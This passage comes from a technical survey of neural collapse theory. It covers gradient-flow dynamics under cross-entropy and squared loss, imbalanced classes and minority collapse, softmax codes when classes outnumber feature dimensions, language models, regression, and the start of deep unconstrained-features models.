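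The theorem also gives no time limit. In the example with two merged classes, a small difference between them grows under gradient flow at rate $\frac13-\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, a difference of $10^{-6}$ takes about 41 units of time to reach order 1, and a difference of $10^{-12}$ takes twice as long.

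## From 2021: where gradient descent goes and how fast

The saddle theorem of Zhu and colleagues relies on weight decay and doesn't bound how long training takes to reach collapse. Without weight decay, any collapse in the unconstrained-features model must result from the path of training. Since 2021, several groups have worked out that path and how fast training follows it.

### Cross-entropy: the lengths diverge and the direction settles

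In *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, Ji and colleagues studied gradient flow on the summed cross-entropy of all $N$ examples, with no penalties and no bias. Once every example is classified correctly, the weights $W$ and features $H$ grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. This direction is the pair $(W,H)$ divided by its total length $\sqrt{\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert H\rVert_F^2}$.

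Let the margin $q_{\min}$ be the smallest gap, over all examples, between the score of the right class and that of a rival. Multiplying $W$ and $H$ by $s$ multiplies every gap by $s^2$, and for large $s$ the loss behaves like $e^{-s^2q_{\min}}$. The narrowest gaps then supply almost all of the gradient, so training mostly widens them. The lower-bound argument for capped lengths also limits the margin:

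$$q_{\min}\le\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert H\rVert_F^2}{2(K-1)\sqrt n},$$

with equality exactly when $(W,H)$ is a collapsed simplex and $\lVert W\rVert_F=\lVert H\rVert_F$. The collapsed simplexes are therefore the global solutions of the minimum-norm separation problem

$$\min_{W,H}\ \tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w_c-w_k,\,h_{i,c}\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,\ c \text{ and } k\ne c .$$

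This resembles the convex maximum-margin problem of Soudry and colleagues, but it is nonconvex because the features are variables too, rather than fixed.

Suppose the total loss falls below $\log2$ at some time. Ji and colleagues proved that every limit of the direction is then the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. For the features, these conditions are

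$$h_{i,c}=\sum_{k\ne c}a_{ick}(w_c-w_k),\qquad a_{ick}\ge0,$$

where $a_{ick}$ can be positive only if the corresponding gap equals 1. The weights satisfy a matching equation. Gradient flow has the same form, $h_{i,c}'=\sum_{k\ne c}p_{ick}(w_c-w_k)$, where $p_{ick}$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class $k$. Along a KKT direction the features therefore grow without turning, at least in the limit.

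The condition on the loss ensures that the network classifies every training example correctly, because a single misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2$. It is stricter than zero training error. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, it requires an average loss below 0.000014.

### A square that keeps its shape

A KKT point need not be a global solution. Ji and colleagues gave an example with four classes and one example each, in which $w_c=h_c$ and

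$$h_1=(1,-1,0,0),\quad h_2=-h_1,\quad h_3=(0,0,1,-1),\quad h_4=-h_3 .$$

The four points are the corners of a square. Each example scores 2 for its own class, $-2$ for the opposite corner and 0 for the two neighbours, so every example is classified correctly. The smallest gap between the correct score and another score is 2, whereas a simplex of the same size has gaps of $8/3$. But the gradient at the square is parallel to the weights and features, so gradient flow that starts there only enlarges the square.

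We can lower the loss by adding $\alpha(1,1,1,1)$ to one pair of opposite corners of the square, subtracting it from the other pair, and rescaling to the original lengths. This folds the square out of its plane, and at $\alpha=\frac12$ it becomes a regular tetrahedron. The average loss falls from 0.254 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.219 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 0.189 at $\alpha=0.5$. More generally, Ji and colleagues proved that unless $(W,H)$ is a collapsed simplex with $\lVert W\rVert_F=\lVert H\rVert_F$, there are points arbitrarily close to it with the same total length and a lower loss.

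They concluded that gradient descent finds only the collapsed directions, and that the algorithm and the loss, not weight decay, cause collapse. The theorems do not fully prove this. Standard results on escaping strict saddles concern critical points at a finite distance, but here the lengths grow to infinity and the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow. Garrod and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that convergence to the global solutions was still unproved, even with equal class sizes.

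The experiments do support part of the claim, because they show that networks can move toward collapse without an explicit penalty. When Ji and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 without weight decay, their measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 all fell. They plotted these measures against $\log\log t$, which suits the model because the gaps grow only like $\log t$. Scatter in directions that don't affect the classifier's output hardly changes, so the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ falls roughly like $1/\log t$. It halves between $t=10^3$ and $t=10^6$, and halves again only at $t=10^{12}$.

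### A start that makes cross-entropy solvable

In December 2025 Garrod and colleagues answered the question for a special family of starting points. They borrowed a method from the theory of linear networks under squared loss. The method chooses a starting point whose singular vectors stay fixed during training, so only the singular values change. This normally fails under cross-entropy because the softmax, which maps scores to probabilities, mixes the singular vectors.

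They found a basis that survives the softmax when $K$ is a power of two. The Sylvester Hadamard matrices have entries $\pm1$ and follow the rule

$$\Phi_1=1,\qquad \Phi_{2K}=\begin{pmatrix}\Phi_K&\Phi_K\\ \Phi_K&-\Phi_K\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the columns of $\Phi_K/\sqrt K$ are the singular vectors of the scores and the classes are numbered from 0 in binary, the score of class $k$ on an example of class $c$ depends only on which binary digits of $k$ and $c$ differ. Every column of the score matrix therefore contains the same numbers in a different order. The softmax acts on each column separately, so the probabilities also depend only on which digits differ, and they have the same singular vectors as the scores.

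Let $a_1,\dots,a_{K-1}$ be the rescaled singular values of the scores, leaving out the one for the all-ones direction, which has no effect. Let $\Psi$ be the matrix $\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top-\Phi_K$ without its first row and column, so that its entries are 0 or 2. The numbers $(\Psi a)_j$ are the gaps between the right score and the $K-1$ rivals. If $W$ and $H$ start with equal singular values, gradient flow reduces to

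$$a_i'=a_i\,\frac{\sum_j\Psi_{ij}\,e^{-(\Psi a)_j}}{1+\sum_je^{-(\Psi a)_j}} .$$

Each $a_i$ grows, and it grows faster if it contributes to narrow gaps. Collapse means that all the $a_i$ are equal. With $\hat a_i=a_i/\sum_ja_j$, Garrod and colleagues proved that

$$\frac1{K-1}\sum_i\log\frac{1}{(K-1)\hat a_i}$$

decreases throughout training and tends to zero from any start in which every $a_i$ is positive. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\hat a$ from the uniform distribution, and it is zero only at collapse.

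The theorem covers only a narrow family of initializations, in which all examples of a class have the same features and the weights already match them. NC1 and NC3 therefore hold at time zero, and the theorem concerns NC2 alone. The resulting paths lie in the subspace that Mixon and colleagues had found to be invariant under squared loss.

### How long the square lasts

For $K=4$ the three gaps are $2(a_1+a_3)$, $2(a_2+a_3)$ and $2(a_1+a_2)$. The square of Ji and colleagues is the case $a_1=a_3$ and $a_2=0$, and $a_2$ measures how far it has folded into a tetrahedron. Let $\rho=a_2/a_1$, with $a_1=a_3$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

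$$\frac{d\log\rho}{d\log a_1}=\tanh(a_1-a_2).$$

While $a_1$ is tiny, $\rho$ hardly changes. Once $a_1$ is large, $\rho$ grows only in proportion to $a_1$, which grows like $\log t$. The table shows the trajectory starting from $a_1=a_3=0.01$ and $a_2=0.0001$; $\rho=1$ corresponds to a tetrahedron.

| Time | $\rho$ | Smallest gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| 6.4 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
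| about 3,000 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.00003 |
| about $10^9$ | 0.22 | 24 | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
| about $10^{23}$ | 0.44 | 58 | $2\times10^{-25}$ |

The theorem guarantees collapse in this example, but no training run would last long enough to reach it. Under squared loss, each value would follow $a_i'=a_i(1-a_i)$ independently, and $a_2$ would come within 1% of the other two by time 14.

With eight or more classes, the path can move away from collapse for a while. Garrod and colleagues started one run with $a=(1,1,1,1,0.001,0.001,0.001)$. After a very brief fall, the squared distance of $\hat a$ from uniform rose for the rest of the run, because the four large singular values cannot contribute evenly to the seven gaps. The fourth is the only large value that contributes to one of the gaps, while at least two large values contribute to each of the others. The smallest gap is widest when the fourth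 value is twice as large as each of the first three, so the flow moves toward that arrangement first.

Ordinary random starts avoid most of this trouble. Garrod and colleagues proved that for small Gaussian weights and features, the early phase of training brings the scores close to a simplex if $d$ is much larger than $K$. For ten classes and 512 features, random-matrix theory predicts that the ratio of the smallest to the largest singular value is roughly 0.6 after this phase, compared with 0.01 in the table. In their simulations with $K=d=4$, small random starts also converged to collapse, and the Hadamard runs matched the reduced equation.

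### Squared loss and the central path

In *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021) first trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks with squared loss on five ten-class image datasets and found all four properties of collapse. NC1 tended to progress faster than under cross-entropy, as the logarithmic slowdown of the cross-entropy model would suggest.

They then split the loss. For given features, let $W_{\mathrm{LS}}$ be the classifier with the lowest squared loss. With centred features, the best bias and no weight decay, the average loss is

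$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}\big(W_{\mathrm{LS}}\Sigma_WW_{\mathrm{LS}}^\top\big)}_{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC1}}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1{2K}\big\lVert W_{\mathrm{LS}}M-(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top)\big\rVert_F^2}_{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC2/3}}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}\big((W-W_{\mathrm{LS}})\Sigma_T(W-W_{\mathrm{LS}})^\top\big)}_{\text{deviation}} .$$

The first term is the error due to scatter within classes, and the second is the error on the class means. The third is the extra loss from using a classifier other than the best one. There is no cross term, because the gradient with respect to $W$ vanishes at $W_{\mathrm{LS}}$. Han and colleagues call the set of points with $W=W_{\mathrm{LS}}$ the central path.

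In the experiments, the deviation became negligible compared with $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC1}}$ early in training and stayed so through the terminal phase. ResNet and DenseNet on STL10 were outliers, with slower or inconsistent convergence. The networks used weight decay, so the measurements do not show whether training without it would also stay near the path.

The term $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC2/3}}$ shrank fastest. Han and colleagues inferred that networks first spread the class means into a simplex and then compress each class. Their own formulas suggest a simpler reason. Let $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_{K-1}$ be the non-zero singular values of the signal-to-noise matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}M$. On the central path,

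$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC1}}=\frac12\sum_j\frac{\omega_j^2}{(\omega_j^2+K)^2},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{NC2/3}}=\frac12\sum_j\frac{K}{(\omega_j^2+K)^2}.$$

In each direction, the second term is $K/\omega_j^2$ times the first, so it becomes small relative to the first whenever the scatter becomes small, whatever shape the class means form. Class means that form a long thin triangle would produce the same curves if the scatter were small. The order in which the two terms vanish is therefore not evidence that NC2 comes before NC1.

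### The renormalised flow

To get exact dynamics, Han and colleagues used the fact that multiplying the centred features by an invertible matrix and refitting the best classifier leaves every prediction unchanged. This let them rescale the features by $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$ after each gradient step, which keeps the within-class covariance equal to the identity. They then took the limit of small steps. The matrix of class means is then the signal-to-noise matrix, and the loss is $\frac12\sum_j1/(\omega_j^2+K)$.

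Each singular value rises in proportion to the slope of this loss, $\omega_j'=C\,\omega_j/(\omega_j^2+K)^2$ for a constant $C$. Integrating gives the closed form in their theorem:

$$K^2\log\omega_j+K\omega_j^2+\tfrac14\omega_j^4=Ct+A_j ,$$

where $A_j$ depends on the start. Every $\omega_j$ grows like $t^{1/4}$, so the signal swamps the noise, which is NC1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest tends to 1, which is NC2, and the 2020 theorem then gives NC3 and NC4. The table follows three classes with $C=1$. The NC1 measure here is $\sum_j1/\omega_j^2$, which is what the usual measure becomes for renormalised features.

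| Time | $\omega_1$ | $\omega_2$ | Ratio | NC1 measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.11 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 3.20 | 2.02 | 0.50 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 3.75 | 4.33 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 7.55 | 7.66 | 1.01 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

The unevenness of the $\omega_j$ decays like $1/t$ and the NC1 measure like $1/\sqrt t$, so in this model NC2 does converge faster than NC1. NC3 converges at the same rate as NC2. The best classifier has singular values $\omega_j/(\omega_j^2+K)$. When the $\omega_j$ are large, these are smallest in the directions where the class means are most spread out, and the classifier matches the class means only when the $\omega_j$ are equal.

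These rates are for a modified flow, and their derivation assumes a global mean of zero, no weight decay, features that stay on the central path and a within-class covariance of full rank. Renormalising does not change the predictions but does change the size of the gradient, so the power $t^{1/4}$ need not carry over to ordinary training. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) shows that a measure of NC1 strictly decreases to zero under gradient flow on the features along the central path. For features that depend on inputs, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that gradient flow leads to NC1 in a three-layer network.

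### What weight decay adds to the speed

With weight decay, convergence near the minimiser becomes linear, so the error shrinks by a constant factor in each unit of time. The rates are easy to find for the summed squared loss with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on both $W$ and $H$. Let the bias take its optimal value, and let $\kappa=\lambda/\sqrt n<1$, which is the earlier $\kappa$ written for a summed loss. Linearising gradient flow around the collapsed solution separates the error into four kinds. The last column gives the time each kind takes to shrink a thousandfold at $\kappa=0.07$, in units of $1/\sqrt n$.

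| Error | Decay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| scores of the class means | $e^{-2(\sqrt n-\lambda)t}$ | 3.7 |
| scatter in directions that the classifier uses | $e^{-\sqrt n\,t}$ | 6.9 |
| mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $HH^\top$ | $e^{-2\lambda t}$ | 49 |
| scatter in all other directions | $e^{-\lambda t}$ | 99 |

The scores settle first, then the mismatch disappears, and full NC1 comes last. The loss alone drives the scores. Until the mismatch disappears, the class means may not form a simplex and the weights may not align with them, even if the product of the weights and class means is already correct.

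These rates are local and exclude the time needed to leave any saddles. To prove linear convergence more generally, theorists use an error bound, an inequality that bounds the distance from a point to the set of critical points by a constant times the gradient norm. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) does this for penalised linear networks, and the unconstrained-features model is the two-layer case. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the last two rates in the table also fall to zero, and the model becomes the unpenalised one that Mixon and colleagues simulated.

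## From 2021: unequal classes and more classes than feature dimensions

The theorems for equal classes explained the simplex that Papyan and colleagues had already observed. A simplex is no longer expected when some classes have more examples than others, when the classes outnumber the feature dimensions by more than one, or when the targets are not single labels. The unconstrained-features model predicts other geometries for these cases, and researchers have compared these predictions with trained networks.

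### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues made the first such prediction. They took $K_A$ majority classes with $n_A$ examples each and $K_B$ minority classes with $n_B$ each, and tracked how the minimiser of the layer-peeled model changed as the ratio $R=n_A/n_B$ grew. Unequal class sizes break the symmetry that the earlier proofs relied on, so Fang and colleagues turned the problem into a convex one that a computer can solve.

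The loss depends on the weights and features only through their inner products, and replacing each feature vector by its class mean never raises the loss or the average squared length. Let $A$ be the $d\times 2K$ matrix whose columns are the $K$ class means and $K$ weight vectors, and let $X=A^\top A$. The scores are entries of $X$, and the limits on average squared length become limits on sums of its diagonal entries. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the problem is convex in $X$ if $X$ may be any positive semidefinite matrix. When $d\ge 2K$, every such matrix equals $A^\top A$ for some $A$, so this convex problem is equivalent to the original.

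For ten classes, the computed angle between minority weight vectors shrank as $R$ grew and reached zero at a finite ratio $R_0$. Beyond $R_0$ all minority classes share one weight vector, so the model gives them equal probabilities on every input. Fang and colleagues proved the merging only in the limit $R\to\infty$.

They then looked for this merging of minority weight vectors in VGG and ResNet networks trained on unbalanced subsets of FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The average cosine between the vectors rose to 1 as $R$ grew. ResNet18 with seven majority classes needed the largest $R$ before the vectors merged, 3000 on FashionMNIST (two examples per minority class) and 5000 on CIFAR10 (one example per minority class). For VGG13 on CIFAR10, the vectors merged at a ratio close to $R_0$. The model's length limits were chosen to fit the trained networks, which partly explains the agreement.

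Oversampling repeats each minority example $w$ times. In the model, this has the same effect as having $wn_B$ examples in each minority class, so $w=R$ restores the simplex. On FashionMNIST with $R=1000$, the best of four oversampling rates raised VGG11's test accuracy on five minority classes from 20.3% to 57.2%. For ResNet18 with three minority classes, accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%. The best rate was never $w=1000$, which equalises the angles.

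### Where the merging begins

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold when penalties replace the length limits. The argument for escaping saddles yields it quickly. Suppose two minority classes have merged, so that all their examples receive the same probabilities. To separate them, add a small multiple of $uv^\top$ to the scores, where $u$ has entries $\pm1/\sqrt2$ for the two classes and $v$ has entries $\pm1/\sqrt{2n_B}$ on their examples. The shared probabilities cancel, and the loss falls at rate $\sqrt{n_B}/N$, whatever those probabilities are. The penalty rises at rate $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. Separation therefore pays only if

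$$N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}<\sqrt{n_B}.$$

For classes of equal size, this is the earlier condition $\kappa<1$. The total $N$ includes the majority examples, so adding more of them can merge the rare classes even when the number of rare examples stays the same.

Hong and Ling proved that the minority classes merge once $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ exceeds $\sqrt{n_B}$, and all classes merge once it exceeds $\sqrt{n_A}$. Between the two thresholds, a strong enough penalty shrinks the vector shared by the minority classes to zero, leaving only the bias to represent them.

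To test this, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with 500 examples per majority class and 100 per minority class. They penalised the last-layer features directly and turned off ordinary weight decay to match the penalties in the theoretical model. The table gives the values of $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ at which classes merged.

| Majority and minority classes | Event | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
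| 5 and 5 | minority classes merge | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 5 and 5 | all classes merge | 0.0075 | at or below 0.0069 |
| 3 and 7 | minority classes merge | 0.0045 | matches |
| 3 and 7 | all classes merge | 0.0102 | 0.0086 to 0.0094 |

The minority threshold also held when Hong and Ling fixed the penalty and varied $n_A$. The networks stopped separating any of the classes earlier than predicted, and the vanishing stage did not clearly appear. Hong and Ling suggest that real networks have a less favourable loss surface than the model.

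They also compared complete score matrices for networks trained on three class sizes at once. The average scores of a VGG13 differed from the model's by about 4% in relative norm, and those of a VGG11 trained on more uneven data differed by about 10%. The error for the VGG13's biases was larger, about 20%.

### Weak penalties and the label matrix

Minority collapse requires a penalty of some strength. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) studied training without one, when the network separates every training example. They analysed the minimum-norm separation problem, whose first-order solutions include the limiting directions of gradient flow. At the minimum-norm solution, the scores equal the centred label matrix $\hat Z = Y-\frac1K\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top$ for any ratio $R$, so each example's correct class scores exactly 1 higher than every other class.

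The proof again uses the nuclear norm, since the smallest total squared length that produces scores $Z$ depends on $\lVert Z\rVert_*$. Write $\hat Z=V\Lambda U^\top$ for the singular value decomposition, and let $B=VU^\top$. All singular values of $B$ are 1, so $\lVert Z\rVert_*\ge\langle B,Z\rangle$ for every $Z$. Each column of $B$ sums to zero, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that its entries for the wrong classes are all negative. If every gap in $Z$ is at least 1, then

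$$\langle B,Z\rangle=\sum_i\sum_{c\ne y_i}(-B_{ci})(Z_{y_i i}-Z_{ci})\ \ge\ \sum_i\sum_{c\ne y_i}(-B_{ci})=\langle B,\hat Z\rangle=\lVert\hat Z\rVert_* ,$$

so no other separating matrix is cheaper.

The weights and features follow from the same decomposition, with $WW^\top=V\Lambda V^\top$ and $H^\top H=U\Lambda U^\top$. When half the classes are in each group, the singular values of $\hat Z$ are $\sqrt{n_A}$ for differences among majority classes, $\sqrt{n_B}$ for differences among minority classes, and $\sqrt{(n_A+n_B)/2}$ for the difference between the groups. If the class sizes are equal, these values are all equal and the geometry is the simplex again. The table shows the geometry for ten classes, five in each group.

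| $R$ | Majority weight length ÷ minority weight length | Angle between minority weights | Angle between minority class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 96.4° | 96.4° |
| 10 | 1.63 | 88.1° | 100.8° |
| 100 | 2.40 | 70.2° | 103.2° |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 47.9° | 104.1° |

As $R$ grows, the minority weights move closer together while the minority class means spread further apart, so NC2 and NC3 both fail. NC1 still holds, because examples with the same label have the same column in $\hat Z$. The minority weights merge only as $R\to\infty$, and they do so slowly. This is consistent with the thresholds of Hong and Ling. For the summed loss, merging requires a penalty above $\sqrt{n_B}$, which is at least 1, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues had independently ruled out merging for penalties below 1/2.

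The penalty changes only the size of the simplex when classes are equal, but it changes the shape when they are unequal. At a minimiser, the loss must fall at the same rate in every direction the scores use. At any multiple of $\hat Z$, these rates are proportional to the singular values of $\hat Z$, which differ. So no positive penalty gives exactly the label-matrix geometry, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that the minimisers approach it as the penalty tends to zero.

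ResNet18 and VGG13 were trained for 350 epochs on unbalanced versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with $R$ up to 100. The networks moved closer to the label-matrix geometry during training and consistently ended closer to it than to the simplex. The fit was worse at $R=100$, worse for features than for weights, and worse for angles than for lengths. Stochastic gradient descent on the unconstrained-features model left the same mismatches after 100,000 epochs, so slow convergence probably accounts for part of them.

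Even with imbalanced classes, the class score vectors can approach a simplex as the dataset grows. Hong and Ling proved this, with an error of order $1/\log N$, when both class sizes grow at a fixed ratio and $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ stays constant. In a ResNet18 with $R=2$, the cosines between these vectors moved toward $-1/9$ as $n_A$ rose from 500 to 5,500. Hong and Ling state the same limit for the weights and features, but their formula contradicts this. It makes $WW^\top$ proportional to $(\bar ZD\bar Z^\top)^{1/2}$, where $\bar Z$ holds the class score vectors and $D$ the class sizes. When the sizes in $D$ are unequal, the weights keep the label-matrix geometry even if $\bar Z$ is a perfect simplex.

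### More classes than a simplex can hold

A simplex ETF with $K$ classes needs at least $K-1$ feature dimensions, but face recognition, document retrieval and language modelling can involve thousands or millions of classes and only a few hundred dimensions.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the simplex when features and weights have length 1 and the scores are $\langle w_k,h\rangle/\tau$ with a small temperature $\tau$. As $\tau\to0$, the example with the narrowest gap dominates the cross-entropy, and minimising the loss becomes maximising that gap. For given weights, the best feature vector for class $k$ achieves the gap

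$$\max_{\lVert h\rVert=1}\ \min_{k'\ne k}\langle w_k-w_{k'},h\rangle=\mathrm{dist}\big(w_k,\ \mathrm{conv}\{w_{k'}\}_{k'\neq k}\big),$$

provided that $w_k$ lies outside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex set that contains them. The best weights therefore maximise the smallest distance between any one vector and the hull of the rest. Jiang and colleagues call such an arrangement a softmax code. When $K\le d+1$ it is the simplex.

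For four classes in the plane, the softmax code is a square, with weights at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The hull of the last three contains the origin, which is its nearest point to $w_1=(1,0)$, so the distance is 1. The best feature vector points from the origin to $w_1$, so it equals $w_1$. If the weights are instead at 0, 60, 180 and 240 degrees, they form a rectangle, and the distance from $w_1$ to the hull of the others falls to $\sin 60^\circ\approx0.87$. At $\tau=0.1$, the lowest possible loss is about 0.00009 for the square and 0.0003 for the rectangle.

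In two dimensions the code is a regular $K$-gon. Its margin, $1-\cos(2\pi/K)$ for $K\ge4$, shrinks quickly as $K$ grows, from 0.69 for five classes to 0.19 for ten. More dimensions allow a larger margin, and by the bounds of Jiang and colleagues, the dimension needed for a given margin grows only like the logarithm of $K$.

Within-class collapse follows for every class that attains the smallest margin. A class with a larger margin can keep some scatter without affecting the smallest one. If every class attains the smallest margin, self-duality holds exactly when the softmax codes coincide with the solutions of the Tammes problem, which asks for points on a sphere whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. Jiang and colleagues proved that they coincide for $d=2$ and for $K\le d+1$, and conjectured that they do in general.

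Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that when $d+2\le K\le2d$, the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements with no acute angle between any two vectors, and every optimal feature vector equals its weight vector. Such arrangements keep each $w_k$ at least 1 from the convex hull of the others, because the others all lie in a half-space at distance 1 from $w_k$. To show that no other arrangement does as well, they used Radon's theorem, by which any $d+2$ or more points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. If the hulls meet only away from the origin, some vector is closer than 1 to the hull of the others. If they meet at the origin, every vector is within 1 of that hull, and an acute angle brings some vector closer than 1.

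The solution in this range is not unique. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Both have margin 1, but Alcala and colleagues proved that the temperature determines which of such tied arrangements has the lower loss. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is 0.000124 for the tetrahedron and pair and 0.000137 for the triangles, but above about $\tau=0.51$ the triangles have the lower loss. At low temperature the loss depends mostly on how many other classes are at right angles to each class, which averages 2.67 for the tetrahedron and pair and 3 for the triangles.

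Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction by training a ResNet18 with only ten feature dimensions on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. At low temperatures, the scatter within classes and the mismatch between classifier weights and class means approached zero, and the smallest margin approached the best value they could compute. At higher temperatures, the margin fell short and test accuracy was lower. When there were many classes, networks that used weight decay instead of fixed lengths did not produce equally long, evenly spaced vectors. The agreement between prediction and experiment therefore depends on building the model's constraints into the network.

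Even then, the unconstrained-features model doesn't predict which classes end up next to each other. In a square, each class has two neighbours and one opposite, and every assignment of classes to corners is equally good in the model. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Cats and dogs became neighbours in all five runs, so the arrangement must depend on the images. When they fixed the weights in advance, test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs and 91.90% or 92.13% for the other two arrangements.

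### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each vocabulary entry is a class. The classes are very unequal in size and usually far outnumber the feature dimensions. Training also stops long before the loss nears zero, and the loss could not reach zero because the same context has different continuations in different texts. If one text continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" and another with "chair", the two examples belong to different classes but have identical features, so the features cannot collapse to a separate point for each next token.

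Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, measured neural collapse across hundreds of language models. Larger models and those trained for longer were closer to collapse, and models closer to collapse generalised better, even among models of the same size. This correlation does not show that collapse causes better generalisation, or that these undertrained models were near any limiting geometry.

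*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) disputes the premise. It treats each context as an example with several correct labels, and finds that collapse by next token does not minimise this loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the geometry that arises instead, in which the singular vectors and values of a matrix recording which tokens follow which contexts determine the word and context vectors. The label-matrix geometry of Thrampoulidis and colleagues is the special case in which every context has only one continuation.

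A three-token example shows the difference. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 can follow the first context, 1 and 3 the second, and 2 and 3 the third. After centring, each column of the matrix is the negative of the centred label of the token that cannot follow that context. The token vectors then form an equilateral triangle, and each context's feature vector points directly away from the token it excludes, midway between the two it allows. The feature vectors of the first two contexts are 120 degrees apart, even though both contexts allow token 1. Contexts that allow the same tokens have the same column and therefore the same features, so a set of possible next tokens plays the role of a class here.

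### Regression

In regression the target is a list of $t$ real numbers, such as a car's speed and steering angle, rather than a class. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found three patterns that replace the usual ones across a range of datasets and architectures. The features collapse to the subspace spanned by their top $t$ principal components. They also collapse to the subspace spanned by the weight vectors. The inner products of the weight vectors take a form that depends on the covariance of the targets.

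The same unconstrained-features model with squared loss explains all three. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_t$ be the standard deviations of the targets along their principal directions, and let the bias be unpenalised. As with the singular values of the class labels, the penalties shrink each one to $\sigma_i-c$, or to zero if $\sigma_i\le c$, where $c=\sqrt{N\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. If every $\sigma_i$ exceeds $c$, the balance between the penalties on $W$ and $H$ gives

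$$WW^\top=\sqrt{\frac{N\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}}\left(\Sigma_Y^{1/2}-cI\right),$$

where $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance of the targets. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and $c=0.05$, the predictions have standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.05, so the weaker direction loses half its spread. Above $c=0.1$ the network ignores that direction and its features occupy one dimension. As in classification with squared loss, the collapse depends on the penalties.

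Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, looked for collapse below the last layer. They counted a layer as collapsed if nearly all the variance of its features lay in $t$ directions. They then checked whether those directions matched the targets, whether they matched the inputs that the weights respond to, and whether a linear fit from that layer predicted the targets about as well as the whole network. They tested eight-layer networks that imitated simulated robots, a ResNet18 that predicted speed and steering from driving images, and a ResNet34 that estimated age from faces. In each case, several of the top layers met all four conditions.

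The dimension of the features in collapsed layers also followed the true dimension of the targets. One dataset lists four runtime measurements for the same matrix-multiplication program, which are so closely related that they amount to one number, and the features occupied about one dimension. On the driving images, networks trained with weight decay of 0.0005 or less reached low training and test error without collapsing, while 0.005 produced collapse. On synthetic data, too much weight decay produced collapsed layers and poor predictions.

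For the last layer, these findings agree with the formula above, including the loss of weak directions. The formula does not cover earlier layers. Rangamani and Unal leave a theory of those layers open, and they doubt that including more layers in the unconstrained-features model will be enough to provide one.

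## From 2022: models with several layers, where full collapse stops being optimal

The plain unconstrained-features model has one level of features, so it cannot describe the layers below the last one. In trained networks, collapse extends to those layers. He and Su reported in 2022 that the NC1 measure falls by a roughly constant factor from each layer to the next, and other groups found versions of the remaining properties in several of the last layers. To explain this deep neural collapse, theorists kept several final layers in the model and treated only the features entering them as free variables. Until 2024, their theorems supported collapse in every layer as the optimum. Then the group that had proved this for two classes at any depth showed that, with more classes and enough layers, lower-rank features achieve a lower loss than full collapse.

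### The deep unconstrained-features model

Let $H_1$ be the free features, $W_1,\dots,W_L$ the weights of the last $L$ layers, and $\sigma$ the ReLU function, applied to each entry. With squared loss and no biases, the deep UFM is

$$\min\ \frac1{2N}\big\lVert W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1H_1))-Y\big\rVert_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\lambda_l}2\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}2\lVert H_1\rVert_F^2 .$$

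For $L=1$ this is the plain model. Write $H_{l+1}=\sigma(W_lH_l)$ for the features that enter layer $l+1$.

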